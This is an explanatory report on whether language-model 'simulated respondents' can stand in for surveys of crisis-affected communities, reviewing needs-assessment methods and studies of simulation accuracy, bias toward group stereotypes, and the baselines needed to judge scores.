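# Simulated survey respondents and the consultation of crisis-affected communities

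## Consultation in a crisis and how simulated respondents work

A simulated respondent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that a researcher prompts to answer survey questions as a described person or population would. Market and public opinion researchers already use them, and in 2026 United Nations agencies opened SimulacraBench, a competition that tests them on unreleased surveys. These agencies work with crisis-affected communities, meaning people living through war, displacement, disaster or hunger whom aid organizations aim to serve. The agencies learn what these people lack and want mostly by asking them. This asking counts as consultation when the answers can change an agency's decisions, and the aid sector's accountability standards call for such consultation.

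### What a needs assessment asks, and of whom

At the end of April 2026, armed men attacked several communities in Ancuabe, a district in northern Mozambique. Local authorities counted about 1,573 families who fled, and aid agencies had to decide what to send them. On 10 and 11 May, interviewers questioned 100 households in two of the places where the families had arrived, along with 14 key informants, people who describe the situation of the whole community. REACH's *Rapid Needs Assessment (RNA)* (2026) found that every household put food among its three most urgent needs, 92% named shelter and 28% named health. All the informants also named food, and 71% named shelter. Health was the third most common need among households, but 86% of informants named household goods such as water containers, kitchen sets and sleeping mats.

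Almost anyone could have guessed that people needed food and shelter. The interviews were more useful further down the list, where following the informants' advice would mean sending kitchen sets, while following the households' advice might mean sending medicine. REACH treats the findings as indicative only, because interviewers worked quickly and covered just two communities.

A needs assessment is a survey or other inquiry that estimates who lacks what, where and how severely, so that agencies can plan aid. The Ancuabe exercise was a rapid one. A multi-sector needs assessment is larger and covers food, water, shelter, health, schooling and safety in one household questionnaire. REACH, a joint initiative of the aid organizations IMPACT Initiatives and Acted and a United Nations satellite-mapping programme, has supported such assessments since 2016 and did so in 17 countries in 2023, according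 to its *Introducing Multi-Sector Needs Assessments (MSNA)* (2025). The results are used in the yearly estimates of "people in need" that help humanitarian planners set priorities. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, runs its own version for refugees. UNHCR's *Multi Sectoral Needs Assessment 2025* (2026) covered more than 3,000 households across 12 states of Sudan.

REACH's plan for Somalia, *2026 Multi-Sector Needs Assessment (MSNA)* (2026), calls for 12,848 household interviews in person and 5,352 by phone within about four weeks. Staff divide the accessible towns into hexagons of one square kilometre and select some at random, with more populous hexagons more likely to be chosen. They then pick five random points in each selected hexagon, and an interviewer walks to the household nearest each point. For newly displaced people, staff sample displacement sites instead of hexagons. Interviewers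 ask, for example, on how many of the last seven days most members of the household ate each kind of food, and what type of assistance would best support the household. The survey is designed for a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 90% confidence for each population group in each district, so a result of 60% is consistent with a true share of about 50% to 70%. When researchers compare a simulation with such a survey, some of the difference may therefore come from error in the survey itself.

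The Somali plan also describes whom it will miss. The in-person sample covers only towns that staff can reach safely, which leaves out rural people. The phone interviews are meant to cover the places staff cannot reach, but they miss households without a phone or a network signal. Many of the phone numbers come from aid organizations' contact lists, so the sample overrepresents people who have already received help. One adult answers for the whole household, so the data do not record the differing views of a wife, a grandfather or a teenager.

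Surveying people also does not guarantee that they are consulted about aid. REACH's *Multi-Sectoral Needs Assessment (MSNA)* (2025) reports on the previous round, in which interviewers reached 6,988 Somali households. Only 17% said anyone had consulted them about the aid they would receive, and most of those believed their opinions had not counted.

### Why agencies are interested

Most published costs are for related kinds of survey. A single nutrition survey cost $15,000 to $30,000, plus the cost of an outside coordinator, according to UNHCR's *SENS Requirements*, a page from 2015 or earlier. The UN's World Food Programme spends about $30 million a year on all its surveys and other data collection, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*. Information about people in a crisis is expensive because someone has to collect it in person, and few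 other datasets can replace it, as the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Risk to Data Availability in 2025* points out.

Funding for this work has shrunk. International humanitarian funding fell by 20% in 2025, to almost a third below its 2023 level, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026). The World Food Programme conducted 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before. IMPACT Initiatives' *Keeping the Light On in a Time of Crisis* (2025) counted only five full and nine partial multi-sector assessments in the 2025 plans, and described rapid assessment capacity as limited in 10 of its 15 priority emergencies. At the beginning of 2026, UNHCR and the International Organization for Migration reported cutting their data staff by around 40%, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to Data Availability on HDX in 2025*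 (2026).

Meanwhile, the number of forcibly displaced people is at a record high. Masaki and Tanner (2026), in *Data on the Forcibly Displaced*, put it at 123.2 million at the end of 2024. They add that Iran, Russia and Türkiye each host more than a million displaced people about whom no public data exist. Surveys that do go ahead return incomplete data. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues, in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, list the common gaps: people hang up before a phone survey ends, skip questions, or answer one round and drop out before the next.

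Cost is a weaker argument for simulation than these figures suggest. The Center for Global Development puts data collection at a fraction of a percent of humanitarian budgets, so an agency that replaced every interview with a model would free very little money for food. Speed and reach are better reasons, but they are harder to achieve because nobody can check simulated answers against real ones in places that interviewers cannot reach.

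### How a simulated respondent is made

A simulated respondent starts with a persona, a description of the person whose answers the researcher wants. For Ancuabe, it might describe a 34-year-old woman who farmed until last month, fled an attack with her three children and now sleeps in a relative's house. The researcher gives the model this persona with a survey question and its answer options, and asks it to reply as that person. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* uses the example of a dietary survey, in which the prompt supplies a demographic profile and instructs the model to describe everything it ate and drank in the past 24 hours. The model returns a plausible day of meals: sweet tea with lemon, grilled chicken, an apple, brown rice.

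A researcher can collect the reply as a single answer, such as "food", or as a set of percentages, such as 70% food, 20% cash and 10% shelter. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them with some randomness, so the single answer from the same persona may be "food" on one run and "cash" on the next. Percentages preserve the model's uncertainty, and a researcher can test whether they are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% turn out right about 70% of the time.

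Because one persona shows little about a population, researchers who use silicon sampling write hundreds or thousands of personas whose traits match those of a real population. They put the same questions to each persona and add up the answers as they would in a survey. If 30% of the real population fled within the last three years, 30% of the personas are written to have done so too. Gligorić links the term to a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, *Out of One, Many*, which gave the language model GPT-3 the backgrounds of real social groups.

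Researchers can match a sample to a population only if they know the population's traits, and in a crisis they may not. For the 2026 assessment in Somalia, REACH had no accurate, current population figures for newly displaced people and had to build its sample from a list of displacement sites. A silicon sample of the same people would need the same list and repeat its mistakes.

Researchers also differ in how they produce the personas. A test on plant-based meat by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr compared three methods: generating a whole batch of respondents with one prompt, generating them one after another, and generating a varied set of personas first and then expanding it into a larger sample. The researchers repeated the survey in three weekly waves and also questioned real people. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own results but not equally good at reproducing human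 ones, according to the research blog *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). An agency therefore cannot check whether a simulation's figures are right by rerunning it.

### Four uses

The most ambitious use of simulated respondents is to replace a survey. Nobody interviews the population, and every figure comes from the model. An agency might want this for a district it cannot reach because of fighting.

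Filling in missing answers, which statisticians call imputation, is much easier for the model. If a man in a camp answers twenty questions and the line drops before the last ten, the model has his twenty answers as well as his age and sex, and its errors affect only the missing ten. MacLennan and colleagues expect that a faithful model could make final results reflect the whole community and not only those who finished. They would also use one to identify the questions that give an agency the most information, which would shorten a phone call or a camp visit.

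Testing a questionnaire is the least risky use of simulated respondents, because their answers never enter the results. Gligorić proposes giving them rival wordings, such as "How often do you eat fruit?" and "Yesterday, did you eat any fruit?", to find ambiguities before any person sees the question. In Somalia, REACH made the kind of clarification such tests are meant to prompt when it explained that "head of household" means the main person who makes decisions for everyone in it. A model may not be confused by the same words as a Somali herder, and REACH still planned a pilot with real interviews.

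The remaining use of simulated respondents is to make estimates from a small real sample more precise. An agency interviews 100 people, simulates those same 100, and measures the difference between the simulated and real answers. Then it simulates 10,000 more people and corrects the result by that difference. If the model overstated demand for cash by eight points among the 100, the agency subtracts eight points from the large simulated estimate. The interviews thus protect the result from the model's bias, and the simulated answers can only add precision. In Gligorić's example they add about 15%, so 100 interviews give roughly the precision of 115. This gain is real but small, and it doesn't show how the model would perform without interviews.

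### Three ways to score a simulation

The most common score compares the share of respondents giving each answer. If 50% of real respondents want food, 30% cash and 20% shelter, and the simulation gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the gaps are 10, 0 and 10 points. The score is half their sum, 10 points, because every point missing from one answer turns up in another and would otherwise be counted twice. In a single Somali district, a gap of that size is within the survey's own margin of error.

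Accuracy on individuals measures whether the model predicts what each particular person said. The figure means little without a baseline. In the 2025 Somali assessment, 79% of households named food among the kinds of support they preferred, so a program that predicted "wants food" for every household would be right 79% of the time without using any information about them. Personas limit this kind of accuracy because two people with the same description get the same prompt. Gligorić shows that among women aged 66 to 70 with the same weight range and ethnicity and no special diet, recorded daily intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories, and the models could not tell the women apart. "Digital twins", simulations modelled on particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views either, according to a study that Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in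 behavioral research*.

A simulation should also preserve the relations between answers. In Ancuabe, 68% of households had no access to land and 88% had trouble getting food. Those figures would fit a community where every landless household and 63% of the others struggled for food, but also one where every household with land and only 82% of the landless did. An agency deciding whether land would relieve hunger needs to know which is true, and a simulation could reproduce both percentages exactly while getting that wrong.

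The simplest relation is between a person's answer and their group. In the invented example below, 1,000 people say whether they want food first. The share of the whole population who do, which survey researchers call the marginal, is the same in every column.

| Group | People | Real survey | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly displaced | 300 | 80% | 59% | 94% |
| Settled residents | 700 | 50% | 59% | 44% |
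| Everyone | 1,000 | 59% | 59% | 59% |

Both simulations get the bottom row exactly right. Simulation A understates the difference between the groups. It counts 63 too few displaced people who want food and 63 too many residents who do, so the errors cancel in the total. Simulation B exaggerates the difference, counting 42 too many displaced people and 42 too few residents. An agency that relied on A would send too little food to the displaced, and one that relied on B would send too little to the residents.

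Real groups differ enough to matter. The Somali figure of 79% for food combines 89% among newly displaced households with 75% among the rest. For shelter, the figures were 51% among the newly displaced and 32% among the rest.

Tests have found both kinds of distortion. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Overall, the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey average, as Simulation A does. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for ethnic minorities.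 On some questions about access to services, which are central to needs assessments, the models' answers showed no differences between groups.

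## Opinion surveys in the United States

Researchers first tried simulated respondents on American voters, and much of the evidence still comes from the United States. Pollsters there have asked the same questions for decades and published the answers. Researchers therefore have many benchmark surveys, which are real surveys they can compare with simulated answers, and language models have a great deal of text to learn from about who believes what. Both are scarce for displacement camps, so the American results probably show the method near its best.

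### The first test, on American voters

Argyle and colleagues published the best-known early test of simulated survey respondents in 2023. They argued that a model contains many patterns of opinion rather than one fixed bias, because its training text comes from many kinds of people. A description of a person can then draw out the pattern typical of people like that. They used the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the relations between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real human groups.

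They set four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell simulated answers from human ones. Readers should also be able to infer the background of the person described from an answer. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt in content and tone. Traits and opinions should go together as they do in human data, so if churchgoers vote Republican more often than other people, simulated churchgoers should too.

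For the main test, the researchers used the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. They turned each respondent's traits into a short first-person text covering race, sex, age, state, party, political outlook and a few habits such as churchgoing. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how the person had voted. The simulated votes correlated with the reported votes at 0.90 to 0.94 across the three elections, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so it could not have included those results.

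The texts stated each person's party, however, and most Americans who call themselves Republicans vote Republican, so anyone who read the texts could have guessed most of the votes. The simulation did badly among independents, whose party affiliation gives no clue to their vote. The test showed that GPT-3 had learned a strong and well-documented link between identity and voting, but not how a model would do on questions where no such link exists.

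### Good averages, wrong relations

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?*, repeated the exercise with a newer model, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They built personas from real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES and had the model answer as each person, rating social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The simulated averages were close to the real ones, within one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. That is a loose standard, since the standard deviation for thermometer questions is often 20 points or more. The simulation reproduced the relations between traits and feelings much less accurately. A regression coefficient estimates how much a rating changes with one trait, such as age, when the other traits stay the same. In 48% of cases, the coefficient from the simulated data differed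 significantly from the real one, and in 32% of those cases it had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated data might conclude that older people feel colder toward a group when they actually feel warmer.

The simulated answers also varied too little. Low variation makes estimates look more precise in standard statistical tests, so a researcher who ran them on simulated data would be more confident in the wrong coefficients than in the right ones. Small changes in the prompt's wording shifted the answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. Aid agencies repeat surveys to see whether conditions are getting better or worse. If they used a commercial model for this, an update to the model could look like a change in people's lives.

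### Predicting the result of an experiment

Simulation has worked best for predicting the results of survey experiments, in which researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show each group a different message or wording, and compare the answers. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ashokkumar and colleagues used language models to predict the results of 70 such experiments on Americans. All 70 were preregistered, meaning that the original researchers had publicly fixed their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

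The researchers gave the model a persona, the text that participants had seen and the question that followed. They averaged its answers over many personas and used the difference in averages between versions of the text as the predicted effect. In their 2024 working paper, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. The correlation was about as high for experiments whose results were still unpublished when the model's training ended, so GPT-4 was not simply recalling published results. However, it overestimated the size of the effects.

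This does not conflict with the failures that Bisbee and colleagues found. Suppose that 40% of people support a vaccination campaign, and 48% support it after reading a message from a doctor. A model predicts 60% without the message and 74% with it. Both figures are at least 20 points too high, but the model correctly predicts that the message increases support. It overestimates the increase, at 14 points instead of 8. If it exaggerates every effect in the same proportion, its predicted effects will correlate perfectly with the real ones, and a researcher who knows the proportion can scale the predictions down.

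Errors that affect both versions equally cancel when a researcher subtracts one result from the other. They remain when an agency estimates how many people support the campaign. A health agency could therefore reasonably use a model to choose which of five messages to try first, but it would have much less reason to trust the model's estimate of how many households lack clean water.

### Familiar questions and new ones

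Many companies that test or promote simulated respondents have money at stake. Verasight, an American firm that has published six reports on the method, sells surveys of its own panel of real people. By contrast, Aaru pitches AI agents for political research, and a company called Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 to build systems that predict human behaviour, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). The survey software company Qualtrics lets clients combine real and simulated panels. Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that recruits its own panel by mailing letters to randomly chosen homes, has tested simulation but reports results only from interviews with real people, as its head of methods explains in its *Q&A*.

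Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe four studies of simulated respondents by the survey company Verasight. The company would gain if simulation failed, but it has published its prompts and question wordings, and in the fourth study it tried to build the strongest simulation it could. For the first study, it wrote personas for 1,500 members of its panel and had GPT-4o-mini answer for them. The simulation missed President Trump's approval rating by about four points. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes to be built, it put the wrong side ahead, and almost none of the simulated respondents answered "don't know". Other models did worse. Morris reported in *Synthetic Sampling Report* that average error ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model.

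The second study, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, added each person's voting record and view of Trump's tariffs, and used a newer model, GPT-5. Predictions of the congressional vote improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse, and the estimate of opinion on immigration was off by 11.3 points. A relevant fact about a respondent usually improves an ordinary statistical model's predictions, because the model has learned from data how that fact relates to the answer. A language model has learned mostly from text and may give the same fact too much or too little weight.

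The fourth study, code-named THESEUS, began with 1,000 anonymous people from American census data. Morris and colleagues estimated each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news habits from about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability that each person would choose each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied about sevenfold between questions:

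| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of Trump's performance as president? | 2.1 |
| Do you approve of the new tariffs? | 5.3 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| Should the government deport all undocumented immigrants? | 9.2 |
| How should Congress balance taxes, social spending and the deficit? | 11.0 |
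| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

The errors on the first two questions are close to the chance error of a real poll of 1,000 people. Party, ideology and past vote account for nearly all the differences between people on both questions, and pollsters have published thousands of results on them. The largest error was on a question about an event that happened after the model's training ended. This is a serious problem for humanitarian use, because needs assessments often take place weeks after an attack or flood.

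When Verasight added recent news to the prompt, accuracy fell on most questions. The prompt included a research summary and an estimate of national opinion, and the simulated people's answers moved toward that estimate regardless of their traits. Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because a larger sample reduces only random error. Combining GPT with Claude left the error about the same. Telling the model to reason through each person's background before answering helped most, cutting the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

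THESEUS also depended heavily on real interviews. It used 15,000 of them, and Verasight puts their cost at $65,000 to $70,000. The THESEUS prompt also specified that people should answer "don't know" 2% to 5% of the time on presidential approval and 18% to 35% of the time on obscure policies. Researchers can write such instructions for the United States because they have decades of polling to draw on, but they would have to guess the rates for people who fled their homes last month.

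One weakness of these tests is that the benchmark came from Verasight's own panel, which has errors too. Elections provide an independent check. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive races. It fixed its forecasts five weeks before the vote, so the model could not have seen the results. The forecasts missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, while polling averages from the same date missed by 6.4. The simulation named the winner in 9 races and the polls in 10. Both were too favourable to Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. With only 14 races, the gap is suggestive at most, and a simulation whose error is within two points of the polling averages' is more useful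 than the earlier studies suggested.

Another advantage of election forecasts is that they can be checked against the official vote count. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes a forecast, which predicts a future outcome, from a measurement, which describes something that exists now. Recht sees nothing wrong with forecasting an election from a model without talking to anyone. A needs assessment is a measurement, and no later official count will show how many families were short of water at the time. The political newsletter article *AI polls are fake polls* makes the related objection that a poll collects new data, whereas a silicon sample only reworks the data that went into the model.

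### Personas built from earlier answers

Researchers have built digital twins, also called digital personas, by giving the model a particular person's answers to earlier surveys, to distinguish between people of the same age, sex and income.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested digital personas against a Dutch survey that has questioned the same households year after year. The researchers gave three models information recorded before 2023 about 500 people and had the models predict those people's answers from 2023 onward. One version of the persona contained 34 background facts. Others added a summary of the person's past answers, or that summary plus the past answers most closely related to the new question.

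On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched people's exact answers 48% of the time when given no personal information. Background facts raised this to between 49% and 52%, depending on the model, and the best persona reached 54%. A long record of someone's own answers therefore improved individual predictions by about six points at most. It improved predictions for the population as a whole much more, reducing the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers, which is 0 when they are identical, from 0.53 to 0.30.

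The researchers also sorted the real people into types by their answers, sorted the digital personas the same way, and compared the two groupings. For almost every persona and model, the groupings agreed no better than chance. An aid agency that used digital personas to divide a camp's residents into types of household would probably assign many families to the wrong type.

The personas did best on politics, religion and family, where answers tend to follow from stable facts about a person. They did worse on social life and leisure, which depend on circumstances, and on questions where people's answers vary widely. Hunger, safety and access to a clinic also depend on circumstances, and displacement changes them abruptly, so what people said before they fled may be a poor guide to their situation now.

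American tests of digital twins have been no more encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared twins with the people they represented in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was about 0.20, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's answers in 94% of outcomes. In a Pew study published in September 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Smith also reports in a chapter of the study that the twins made some answers look nearly universal when real opinion was divided.

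Jia and colleagues found that accuracy was about equal for men and women, across age groups and across types of household. They did not compare people by schooling, income or ethnicity, so their result does not contradict Ratto's finding that models are less accurate for people with little schooling or income.

### Why groups come out flat

Verasight's third study gives an example of a flattened group. In December 2025 the company invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, asked real Americans those questions, and had GPT-5.2 answer for the same people. Over 52 questions, most of them not about politics, the average error was 14.5 points. One question, very similar to those used in needs assessments, was how often in the last six months it had been easy to get the health care, tests or treatment the person needed. The table gives the share who answered "usually" or "always",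 calculated from the results in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*.

| Household income | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 73% | 0% |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 77% | 35% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 85% | 88% |
| Over $150,000 | 84% | 96% |

Real people with the highest incomes found care easy to get somewhat more often than those with the lowest. In the simulation, income almost entirely determined the answers. All the simulated people in the lowest income group answered "sometimes", but only 17% of the real people in that group did. No simulated person answered "never", although 10% of the real people in the lowest group did, and an agency would most want to find those people. The simulation thus exaggerated the differences between income groups and understated those within them.

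Part of the reason is how the researchers collected the answers. Suppose a model estimates that 55% of people on low incomes would answer "sometimes". If it has to give one answer per simulated person, it may give the most likely one every time, so 100% of them answer "sometimes". Real people on the same income differ in their answers because of details the persona leaves out, such as a chronic illness or a clinic next door.

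In the THESEUS study, the model gave probabilities instead of single answers, and the distortion went the other way. Simulated Democrats looked less Democratic, and simulated Republicans less Republican, than real ones. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, but 6.6 for the whole population because the two errors partly cancelled. The Senate forecasts also used probabilities, and most differences between groups of simulated voters were in the right direction but too small. A model that spreads its probabilities too evenly across answers would produce this pattern. Verasight estimated each person's party, ideology and past vote separately, which may have added to the effect by creating people with unlikely combinations of views.

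A second cause may be the way companies train chatbots. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further with human ratings of its replies. Raters tend to prefer polite, balanced answers, so this training can push the model toward opinions that few people would object to, whatever persona it is given. This might explain the simulated replies when Verasight asked another question, about how important an undergraduate degree is in the job market. Every simulated person, regardless of age, income or party, answered "somewhat important". Among real people, 43% chose that answer, 20% said "extremely important" and 15% called a degree unimportant.

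Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) identified another cause in the training text. People who write online seldom state their ethnicity or disability, and much of the text that does mention a group comes from people outside it. A prompt that names a group may therefore lead a model to repeat what outsiders say about its members. The researchers compared the output of four language models with answers from 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some participants wrote as members of their own group, and others imitated a group to which they did not belong. For several identities, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. The models also gave a narrower range of answers than people did.

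Some changes to the prompt, such as giving the persona a name common in a group instead of stating the group, reduced these problems but did not remove them. Correcting the remaining error would require knowing its direction, but Ratto found that this varies by model, so two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. The models also rarely identified which groups differed most from each other.

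The outsider problem is probably worse for people in a crisis. Much of what appears in English about refugees is written by journalists, aid workers and officials, often to show how badly refugees need help. A model trained on such text may give a simulated refugee the needs that appear most often in fundraising appeals, and leave out whatever refugees discuss mainly among themselves.

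## Surveys across countries and languages

A few organizations ask people in many countries the same questions, so researchers can compare simulated answers with real ones outside the United States too. The World Values Survey covers religion, family, work and government in more than 60 countries, and Pew Research Center runs the Global Attitudes surveys. Simulated answers usually match these surveys less well than they match American ones. The gap comes partly from the models and partly from how researchers question them.

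### Naming the country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA, an early test of this kind. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The researchers put the questions to one chatbot model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They scored how similar these probabilities were to each country's shares, with 1 meaning identical, and averaged each country's score over all the questions.

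When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions where people were divided, the model put almost all its probability on one answer. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the real surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

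The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond, and its answers became most similar to that country's, but some were caricatures. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as in the United States. Answering as a Russian, the model gave that option a probability of 74%. It gave "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose, 0.5%, and explained its answer by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

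*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) measured how much naming a respondent's country improves simulated survey answers. Wang tested two small models that anyone can download on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which samples people at random in 30 countries. Wang wrote personas for 685 real respondents in each country and, for each question, correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones. With only sex, age and year of birth in the persona, the median correlation was -0.03, or essentially none. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Further details about schooling, work, politics and household did not consistently improve the results, and household income made them slightly worse.

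The models did worse with a false country name than with none, so they were responding to the particular country. But they seem to have had one expectation for each country and adjusted it very little for the individual. Within a country, the correlation between simulated and real individuals was about 0.03, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary statistical model using five background traits.

Wang also predicted each country's average from the real averages of its neighbours, without using a language model. This method ranked the countries about as well as the simulation did, but it estimated the averages much more accurately. Its typical error was 6% of the length of the answer scale, compared with 18% for the simulation, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Larger models might narrow this gap, but an aid agency with recent surveys from two neighbouring districts should try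 averaging them before it tries a simulation.

### The model against a lookup table

The neighbour average is a baseline for estimating whole countries. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built one for predicting individuals. They ran four models with the same prompts and scoring on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

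Chen and colleagues' baseline is a lookup table of real answers. To predict what a young Kenyan with secondary schooling would say, the table returns the most common answer among real Kenyans of that age group and schooling. If it holds fewer than 20 such people, it uses all Kenyans, and if there are still too few, it uses everyone who answered the question. For Americans, the table uses schooling, race, sex and political views. Chen and colleagues filled it with answers from half of the real respondents and tested it on people from the other half, so it never contained the answer of the person it was predicting.

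The table below gives the share of individual answers that each method predicted exactly when the models had to give a single answer.

| Method | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

The first row is needed to judge Claude Haiku's accuracy. Haiku predicted Americans' answers correctly almost 59% of the time, but the lookup table did equally well without a language model, and a standard statistical model using the same traits reached 62%. In the international survey, where many questions have ten possible answers, Haiku scored 25%, 14 points below the lookup table.

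Chen and colleagues checked whether exact matching was too strict for long scales, where an answer of 7 is nearly right if the person said 8. Giving credit for near misses narrowed the gap between the models and the lookup table but did not close it. On the international questions, the best model was off by 1.83 scale points on average and the lookup table by 1.74. Asking the models for percentages instead of a single answer also helped, but the best result was still 11 points below the table.

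The lookup table has a large advantage because it contains thousands of real answers from the same survey. An agency couldn't build one for a population that no one has interviewed. The comparison therefore applies to an agency that already has a survey and wants to know whether it could learn more about individuals from a model. For a population without a survey, an average from similar places, like Wang's, is the fairer baseline.

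The models were much better at estimating the answers of whole populations, especially when the researchers asked for percentages, but they were poor at estimating differences between groups. Real people's views on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for everyone differed by less than 5 points across education levels, compared with 74 points in Claude Sonnet's simulation. Sonnet also misidentified the group most inclined to a view in 72% of the international comparisons and half of the American ones. Some of the international comparisons covered 63 countries, which makes the top one hard to guess, so 72% probably overstates the problem for an agency comparing three or four groups in one district.

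This and Wang's result can both be true, even though the simulated country averages there had only about a quarter of the real spread. A model that gives nearly everyone in a group the same answer can understate the distance between groups and still make group membership look decisive. For example, if every simulated Norwegian answers 6 on a ten-point scale and every simulated Bulgarian answers 5, the two averages are only one point apart, but a person's country predicts the answer perfectly, and the share of people answering above 5 is 0% in Bulgaria and 100% in Norway.

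### A high score in Chile

A test in Chile shows how a score can mislead without a baseline. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) used a face-to-face survey of 1,482 people that the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a Chilean research centre, conducted in August and September 2024. The researchers wrote two personas for each respondent, one with background traits only and one that added political interest and ideology. They first tried 13 models on one question, which asked people to rate the country's economy on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. The models matched between 44% and 55% of individual answers. Adding political attitudes helped some models and hurt others.

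Four models then answered 16 questions, producing 189,696 simulated answers. On trust in political parties, three of the models matched 94.0% of the real answers, and the researchers called the performance on trust questions excellent. However, those three models had identical scores on every measure, including 88.3% for precision (the share of a model's predictions of each answer that are correct, averaged with more weight on common answers).

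A program that gave everyone the most common answer would produce the same figures if 94% of Chileans gave that answer. Its precision would be 94% for the common answer and zero for the other, or about 88% when weighted by the share of people who gave each answer. The results for trust in Congress fit the same pattern, with two of the models reaching 89.3% accuracy and 79.7% precision. The models had probably learned that almost all Chileans distrust parties and Congress, which is true and useful, but they did not identify the few who trust them.

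The researchers also checked for bias by comparing accuracy between urban and rural people, women and men, and four age groups. The only clear difference was slightly better accuracy for people aged 45 to 59. They did not test schooling or income, the traits on which Ratto found the largest errors in North America.

### One score for many surveys

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 datasets covering people in more than 130 countries and tests 45 models on them. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality questionnaires. The models estimated the share of a group that gave each answer, and the baseline was an even split across the answers.

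In the earlier example, where 50% of people wanted food, 30% cash and 20% shelter, the simulation was wrong by 10 points. An even split, with a third of people choosing each answer, would be wrong by about 17 points. The simulation's error is 40% smaller, so it scores 40 out of 100. A perfect simulation scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. When real answers are close to even, the even split's error is close to zero and dividing by it gives unstable scores, so Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average error over a whole dataset.

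The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models scored higher. The best ones all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models probably do better. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference (Claude scored 39.5 with it), although it had reduced the error in Verasight's THESEUS study of Americans.

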